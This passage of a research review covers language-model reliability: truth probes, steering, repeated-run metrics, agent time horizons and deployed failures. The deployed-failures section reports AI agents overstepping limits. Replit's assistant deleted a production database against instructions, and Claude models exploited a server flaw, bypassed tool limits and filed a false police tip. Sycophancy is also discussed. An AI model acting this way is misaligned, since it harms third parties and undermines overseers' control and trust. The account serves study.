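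This criticism applies only partly to Gekhman and colleagues. K depends on how answers rank, and a misplaced threshold doesn't change their ranking. Their probe also beat the model's own judgement of whether each answer was true. But Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write free answers, ten features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as a probe does. Some of a probe's accuracy may therefore come from clues visible in the answer.

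A threshold may also account for part of a medical result. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with a ranking score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and calls the result a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. But the share of hazards caught depends on the threshold for raising an alarm, and the ranking score does not. A doctor who ranked every patient's risk perfectly could still miss half the emergencies if she set that threshold too high.

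### What a probe may be detecting

In most data used to train probes, true statements are also more plausible, more familiar and more likely to win agreement than false ones. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe trained on only one kind of conversation can mislead. Jayabahu trained a model to tell an ally a secret digit, 0 or 1, and to tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had a ranking score of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. With an ally, the true digit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so the first probe could have learned either one, and its low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from inspection. The digit was written in the prompt,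 so the second probe may only have been detecting a stored copy of it.

A probe may also detect how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes trained on a model's own activations with probes trained on a different model's activations, using both to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Where the models disagreed, the probes trained on the model's own activations did about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics. In *GRADE* (2026), activations clearly separated prompts with added documents from prompts without them, but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

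Defenders of probes can point to the tests that rule out wording as the explanation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) adds another test, which compares false statements that historical figures would have believed with false statements they would have rejected. The direction that separates these two groups is almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe isn't simply detecting what a character would say. But a probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

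### Recognising a name

The most detailed account of what determines whether a model answers concerns names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few components from a large learned set, and found one component that was active for known names of every type, such as the song "Yellow Submarine", and another that was active for unknown names, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

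These components were found in the base model, but changing them also affected the chat model. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smaller chat model decline almost every question in the test, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that component from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

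Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training reused a mechanism the base model already had. The ability to recognise a name seems to be learned in pretraining. The habit of answering "I don't know" when a name is unfamiliar comes later, and researchers can strengthen or remove it separately.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted the model for the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it. When the prompt was plain text to continue, the model produced a guess, pickleball. When a user asked the question in a chat, it produced an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a record of him.

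Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a group of components that favour "I can't answer" and are active by default in a chat. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, components for known names suppress this group and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-name components for Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, it quite consistently answered that he plays chess.

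The same suppression can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-name components, which suppressed the default refusal even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. Weakening those components enough made Haiku decline to answer. This suppression may also explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested hallucinated more about obscure real works than about invented ones.

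In the Karpathy case, the model tended to decline questions it couldn't answer. It failed because it treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer. This was an error in assessing its own knowledge, and therefore a failure of ability.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change the components by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the unknown-name components didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. They think they have found only part of the mechanism.

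### Steering a model towards the truth

Steering changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. In the usual procedure, described in *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers choose the parts of the network most closely linked to truthfulness. For each part, they subtract its average activation on untruthful answers from its average on truthful ones to get a vector v. As the model generates text, they add εv to that part's activation, where ε sets the strength of the steering.

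Steering works better when the right parts of the model are chosen. Zhan and colleagues' way of choosing them improved truthfulness by an average of 20%, and by up to 81.5%, over an influential method from 2023. These are relative gains over another steering method, so they don't show how much better a steered model is than an unsteered one. Poor choices can make a model worse. For example, one model originally answered that it had no comment when asked to name the villainous Gremlin. The correct answer is Stripe, but under the older method the model confidently named the wrong character.

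Ying and colleagues found much smaller effects on 1,024 factual questions. They measured how steering changed the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio itself by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. Steering mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one. A direction that detects truth well can therefore still be a poor way to make a model answer correctly.

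Amin makes the largest claim, stating in the abstract that adding a truth direction "corrects 60% of misaligned outputs" in small models. But the results section reports how often steering *changed* the output, which was 60% of prompts for a model with 410 million parameters, 30% at 1 billion and 20% at 2.8 billion. Amin describes no comparison with correct answers, and treats the unchanged outputs as cases that needed no correction. In one example, the prompt is "If all birds can fly and penguins are birds, then...". The unsteered model wrote about a free-trade agreement with Canada, while the steered one wrote that the Antarctic is a paradise for penguins. The steered output is closer to the subject, but it doesn't draw the conclusion that follows from the prompt, which is that penguins can fly.

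Even a measured improvement may not come from a change in honesty. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), steering a model along an internal direction raised its faithfulness to its task from 76% to 93% on 100 examples. The researchers then looked at the words linked to that direction and found "according" and its translations at one end, and words such as "despite" and "unfortunately" at the other. They concluded that the direction represents a style of reporting what a source says rather than faithfulness as a value.

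### Playing a part

Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested whether a model's statements can change while its representation of the facts stays the same. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". They used a truth probe to score such beliefs on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

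Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it speak convincingly as the person, but raised the probe's truth score for the person's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. When asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended these beliefs just 14% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character. Before training, these respectable old errors must already have scored about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods, which suggests that plausibility affects the probe somewhat.

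Training that causes emergent misalignment had a larger effect on the model's grasp of the facts. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards true, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a wider test. So training can make a model say false things while leaving its grasp of the facts nearly intact, or it can alter both.

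The model's behaviour doesn't reliably show which of these has happened. Models given a more thorough kind of character training defended their character's false beliefs 62% of the time, slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own, yet those beliefs had moved only 0.12 towards true.

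## Repeated runs: whether success once means success every time

A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong the next time, and a test that asks each question once can't reveal this. Researchers who repeat their tests usually report two measures. *pass@k* is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k runs, and *pass^k* is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

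pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds 97% of the time has a pass@4 of nearly 100% and a pass^4 of about 89%. For the model that got 4,738 + 2,965 right 70% of the time, the figures are 99% and 24%.

Which measure matters more depends on whether anyone can recognise a good result. A programmer with automatic tests can run an agent four times and keep the version that passes. An airline whose agent decides on refunds gets one attempt per customer, so it needs the agent to be right every time.

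Pass@k and pass^k are imperfect measures of capability and reliability because both depend on the choice of k. With enough runs, pass@k approaches 100% for any model that sometimes succeeds, and pass^k approaches zero for any model that sometimes fails. A model that guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question has a pass@4 of 94%, although it is no more able to answer the question than Kenny's darts player is to hit the bull. A high pass@k is good evidence of ability only when a lucky success is unlikely.

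### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether leading models can answer easy questions every time. It has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related ones. One prompt has a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

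The researchers tested 18 models. Their strict measure, family pass^4, counts a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly in all four runs, 16 correct answers in total. Family pass@4 is more lenient, because repeated attempts help the model's score.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single run and scored 100% on the lenient measure. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Weaker models did far worse on the strict measure. Among the twelve models Kelly and colleagues feature most prominently, strict scores went as low as 18.6%, while no lenient score was below 98.5%.

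These figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers wrote each family around a seed prompt, which they kept only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four runs. They also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary person. Like the filtered questions in TruthfulQA, the prompts therefore overrepresent known weaknesses. The comparison between models is still informative, though it may be slightly unfair to the five used for filtering.

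### Slips and missing abilities

Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail these tasks because they lack the capability or because they don't use it consistently. The perfect lenient scores suggest inconsistency, but simple arithmetic suggests inconsistency is only part of the answer.

If each answer had an independent 98% chance of being right, all 16 answers would be right about 72% of the time. At 97%, the figure is 61%. The top five models did much better, so their wrong answers must be concentrated in relatively few families.

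Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98% of the prompts correctly in a single run, the top of the reported range. The 2% it got wrong would all be in the 7.6% of families where it made any errors. About a quarter of its answers in those families would be wrong, an average of roughly four out of 16 per family. The model might usually fail one of the four prompts, or it might fail each of them a quarter of the time. In the first case, it would be more natural to say that the model can't do that version of the task. An occasional success doesn't rule this out, because a model that picked at random from four plausible numbers of mugs would get the right number at least once in four runs 68% of the time.

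The kinds of error also suggest missing ability. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors involving text and symbols. Rechecking an answer should catch a careless slip, but it won't help a model that can't make out the steam. The Russian technology site iXBT reports a similar result from a separate visual test by Scale Labs, in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). Across 25 models and more than 8,500 wrong answers, failures of perception caused 94% of the errors and faulty logic caused 5%. More reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy.

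Failures on longer tasks also cluster on particular ones. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, usually runs each agent six times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. A 50% success rate is therefore often an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, rather than an even chance of success on each one.

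### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conducted the broadest study of reliability in AI agents, dividing reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors.

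Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents can have the same accuracy but very different consistency. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40, while another has a 60% chance of success on every task.

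| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Rabanser and colleagues consider the steady agent far more manageable, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else. But the erratic agent has some ability on every task, including 40 on which the steady agent has none. Someone who could easily check the results would prefer the erratic agent.

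The researchers ran each task five times, which is too few to measure this precisely. An agent with a 60% chance of success will sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row by luck, so the erratic agent's score would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04. Where possible, the researchers also made the models' sampling as predictable as they could, which they acknowledge may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

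Consistency also covers whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. The other tests and the broad trends were:

| Dimension | What the researchers tested | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs of the same task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already coped well with failures and formats; modest gains on rewording |
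| Predictability | The agent's confidence in its work after finishing | Better calibration; better at telling success from failure on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Rule violations, such as a wrong refund, and their severity | Fewer violations |

Overall reliability, a score that leaves out safety, improved only slightly over two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled real technical faults well, but some did worse when a request was merely reworded. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

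This is good evidence that reliability doesn't automatically follow from higher accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have deliberately trained for the two things that clearly improved, calibration and safety, although they can't confirm this for commercial models. If they are right, the pattern fits the add-on view, which predicts improvement where developers worked for it and little elsewhere.

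The consistency result is harder to interpret, because an agent's consistency can fall as it learns. If its success rate on a task rises from zero to 50% and then to 100%, its consistency on that task goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. A better model that sometimes solves hard tasks can score lower on consistency than a model that always fails them. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem, but the smaller models may just have failed more consistently.

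Faulty tests can make a model look less reliable than it is. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks, nearly all the agents scored better on predictability, especially calibration, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

### Whether a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway

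Reliability needs to be measured separately while models are imperfect, because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. This need would disappear if a model were always right, since it would then be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by expressing complete certainty every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but call it "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

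The objection partly applies well before accuracy is perfect. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, so an agent with accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but 0.64 at 90%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy and consistency therefore can't be fully independent on any fixed set of tasks, because rising accuracy eventually forces consistency up.

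But a minimum that sounds high may be too low for practical use. The top models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly, which guarantees a consistency of at least 0.85 within the test. On average, they still gave at least one wrong answer in about one family in seven. An airline that handles thousands of refunds a day would notice these errors.

The objection also holds only if the model is right on every run, and a perfect test score doesn't establish that. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each of 100 tasks will get all 100 right in a single pass about 37% of the time. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee success when the tasks are reworded. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a model can do well on a benchmark and then do much worse when the input changes slightly.

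So the objection is right about tasks that a model has nearly mastered, and the reply about tasks it can do only some of the time. Much of the work people now want to give agents is in between, where accuracy and reliability can differ considerably. But this doesn't make reliability an add-on, because an erratic agent that learns to succeed on every run has become more capable by any ordinary standard.

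### Small errors in long tasks

The case for treating reliability as a capability is strongest for long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the whole, then the task succeeds with probability p^n, the same formula as for pass^k. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that a model can complete with success rate s:

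H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, a model that gets 98% of steps right can complete about 34 steps, one that gets 99% right can complete 69, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete 693. Going from 98% to 99% adds only one point on a test of single steps, but it roughly doubles the length of the tasks the model can complete.

A model with 90% accuracy per step would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. By the standard in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a success rate this close to zero means the model lacks the ability to do the task. The model can do each step, but not reliably enough to do all 100 in a row. Whether we call this unreliability or incapacity depends on whether we are talking about the step or the whole task.

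Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate this effect. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and planning the task required.

All but the two smallest of the seven models tested were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant success rate of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on each turn therefore fell as the task went on.

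To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy on turn 100 was lower than at the start, so the conversation's length was part of the cause. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. The models seem to have continued the pattern of mistakes in the conversation, much as Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. Larger models were no less affected by earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

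This experiment gives each side some support. A model that gets the same step right after a clean history and wrong after a faulty one can do that step but fails to, so the failure resembles a disposition. But larger models lasted many more turns, even though the small ones already knew everything the task required. Reasoning, which improves general ability, had an even larger effect. When the researchers asked for many steps in a single reply, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, completed over 2,100. In this experiment, reliability improved with general ability and did not have to be added separately.

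### The half-life of an agent

METR's *time horizon* can be used to study the same effect in realistic work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, so it is always shorter.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's early data. An agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

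On this model, the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time could complete only nine-minute tasks 99% of the time. Ord estimated that, at the rate of progress METR had measured by then, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon.

A constant failure rate now looks too simple. According to Zhao, Ord himself concluded in 2026 that the rate probably declines as a task goes on, because agents do better on very long tasks than his model predicts. OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents in the company completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. If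 the failure rate were constant, they would have completed about 21% of the longer tasks.

Zhao proves that such curves can't show how the failure rate changes *within* a task. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Its success rate on two-hour tasks is 76% of its rate on one-hour tasks, and its rate on three-hour tasks is 81% of its rate on two-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

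Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk of failure as one run of a two-hour task. The agent in the example would then succeed on both one-hour runs 53% of the time, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. By the same reasoning, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. But Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it to be only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. Runs of the same task therefore have the same outcome more often than they would if failures occurred randomly at a constant rate.

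Zhao offers two explanations, and METR's data can't distinguish between them. The failure rate may rise as an agent works through a task, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Or the time a person needs for a task may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI, so that some tasks of a given length are easy for the agent and others are beyond its ability. In that case, some of what looks like unreliability would again be missing ability.

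### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Ord reports that in METR's early data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. This favours the view that reliability improves along with capability, at least up to a success rate of 80%.

However, the gap between the two horizons varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, close to Ord's prediction. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, no better than some older models. A constant failure rate would have put its 80% horizon at about an hour and a half.

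Horizons have since become much longer and harder to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

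Agents are much less reliable on everyday work. From the companies' own figures, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's has causes other than unreliability. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while real work is messier. METR also bases its times on people who are new to the job, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster.

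Nobody has comparable figures for the success rates that many businesses would want. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to complete, even a perfect agent could not score above 98%.

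## Failures in deployed systems

Tests can hardly measure success rates of 99% or more, but people use deployed systems so often that even rare failures turn up. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 runs, but would occur about a hundred times in a million uses. People also use these systems in ways no tester planned, and then act on the output. Unreliability worries them most, according to an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people that Rabanser and colleagues cite.

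Reports of failures are poor evidence of how often AI systems fail, because nobody outside the companies knows how often people use them. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, and 1% of them cite an invented case. Two years later they file 200,000, and the share has dropped to 0.2%. The number of bad briefs has risen from 100 to 400, even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was. Reporting is also uneven, since an embarrassing failure in a courtroom is more likely to make the news than a wrong recipe. Finally, lawyers misquoted judges before chatbots existed, and incident reports can't show how many errors the same people would have made without AI.

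### Wrong advice and a deleted database

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page where the airline explained this. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia and won in 2024.

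Air Canada's chatbot probably gave the wrong answer because it lacked the right information, but the case is weak evidence about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. No one knows whether it would have answered correctly on a second try.

In 2025, an AI assistant from the programming company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation here, because the assistant had been given the rule. It may have been inclined to disregard rules that got in its way, or it may have followed them nearly every time and slipped once. A single incident fits both explanations. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a case of unreliability, along with an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent and illegal business advice from a New York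 City government chatbot. The chatbot's advice looks more like ignorance of the law.

The deletion also shows why averages are a bad summary of this kind of risk. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average score.

### Invented citations in court

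The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about filings with AI-generated errors. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The legal-technology company Vaquill reports that the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

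The true number is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many fabrications go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, which seldom publish them where Charlotin could find them.

It is harder to say whether the problem is getting worse. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the database had 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, more than the 526 from all of 2025. But Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the peak came early in the year. Some of the fall may also be due to contributors adding cases late, which always makes the latest quarters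 look low at first. If the fall is real, better models or more checking by lawyers could explain it.

Legal Reader also describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 such errors. Invented cases made up 53%, wrong descriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Models usually invent cases by guessing where they lack knowledge. Legal citations all follow the same format, so a model can easily produce a convincing one, as Charlotin points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Wrong descriptions of real cases may be harder to eliminate, because web search in *HalluHard* was less effective at preventing false accounts of real sources than invented sources.

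People also contributed to these failures. In one case from May 2026, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a Louisiana lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original rulings or misrepresented them. This was carelessness rather than misuse, since a lawyer has little to gain from a citation that his opponent can look up.

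### Persistence and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes incidents from the company's own tests and internal work. These weren't customers' deployments, but several took place on live websites, including some run by government agencies. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that normally required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in one of their tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

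Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the server incident. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a script that returned any file on request, read the script's code, and used a flaw in it to finish its calculations. A weaker model would probably have had to give up. The model's skill made the failure worse, as people who see good conduct as separate from capability would expect.

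Other incidents in the same report were ordinary mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. A better grasp of how the website worked would have prevented this.

A false police tip from Haiku 4.5 is harder to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam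 and never reached the detectives.

No human misuse was involved, and more knowledge about the murder wouldn't have helped, since the honest course was to leave the form alone. The tip is therefore closer to a statement the model knew was false than to a mistake caused by missing knowledge. But Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the tip was not a lie as the MASK study defines one, though it still fails the stricter honesty test in *Truthful AI* because the model had no reason to believe it.

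Anthropic could read the transcript, which no one can do for most of the court cases. It still took the company ten weeks to find the tip in its own records.

### The same questions every day

Researchers who ask a fixed set of questions know the total number of answers they collected. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a 2026 benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks in which staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. They also annotated by hand the repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

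The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods about some of the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

The outdated figures suggest missing knowledge, or at least a failure to look for newer information. The error about the four nations is more ambiguous, because a chatbot that leaves out Scotland may describe the Scottish rule correctly when asked.

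A deployed system may answer the same question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday for several reasons. The model may have sampled a different answer by chance, a web search may have turned up a better page, or the developer may have changed the model overnight. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how chatbots reinforce users' delusions, tested the same API endpoint (the address through which programs reach a model) twice in two months and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. A product that changes like this would seem unreliable to its users even if each version of the model were perfectly consistent.

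### Which weaknesses fade

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) covers a much longer period. The two Stanford researchers repeated the original set-ups of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by model release date, on a scale where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has gone. They counted a finding as "expired" if its line had dropped to 0.2 or less by 30 September 2026.

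One finding from 2023 was that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. If the scale follows that percentage, the finding would count as expired once the trend fell to 11%, so a fault can remain after a finding is labeled expired. This fault has nearly disappeared, since recent models rarely invented a reference in response to the same prompts.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
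|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters; inventing references; abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucinating in niche subjects; inventing names of software packages; giving in to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praising what the user prefers; favouring one's own text when judging; picking uneven "random" numbers |

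The expired findings lasted an average of about 16 months after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of Nature's coverage. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks, but their tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. The average excludes weaknesses that have not yet expired. The Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable in new models two years after publication.

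The expired findings are mostly failures of ability, while most of those that persist or have grown concern preference and judgement. This fits the distinction between capability and disposition quite well, but sycophancy doesn't belong clearly to either category. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The tendency to match praise to the user's preference has grown. A plausible reason is that graders can check whether a model kept to the correct answer, but they have no answer key for judging the quality of a poem.

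Developers can reduce flattery. Губайловский writes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it praised all their ideas, even harmful ones. The company admitted that it had relied too much on users' instant ratings in training. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but the amount was still substantial.

The study can't separate general progress from deliberate repair. Developers know about widely cited weaknesses, and may have trained their models to count the letters in "strawberry" because that failure was well known. Obscure weaknesses may last longer. Striking early results also tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiments, even if the models haven't improved.

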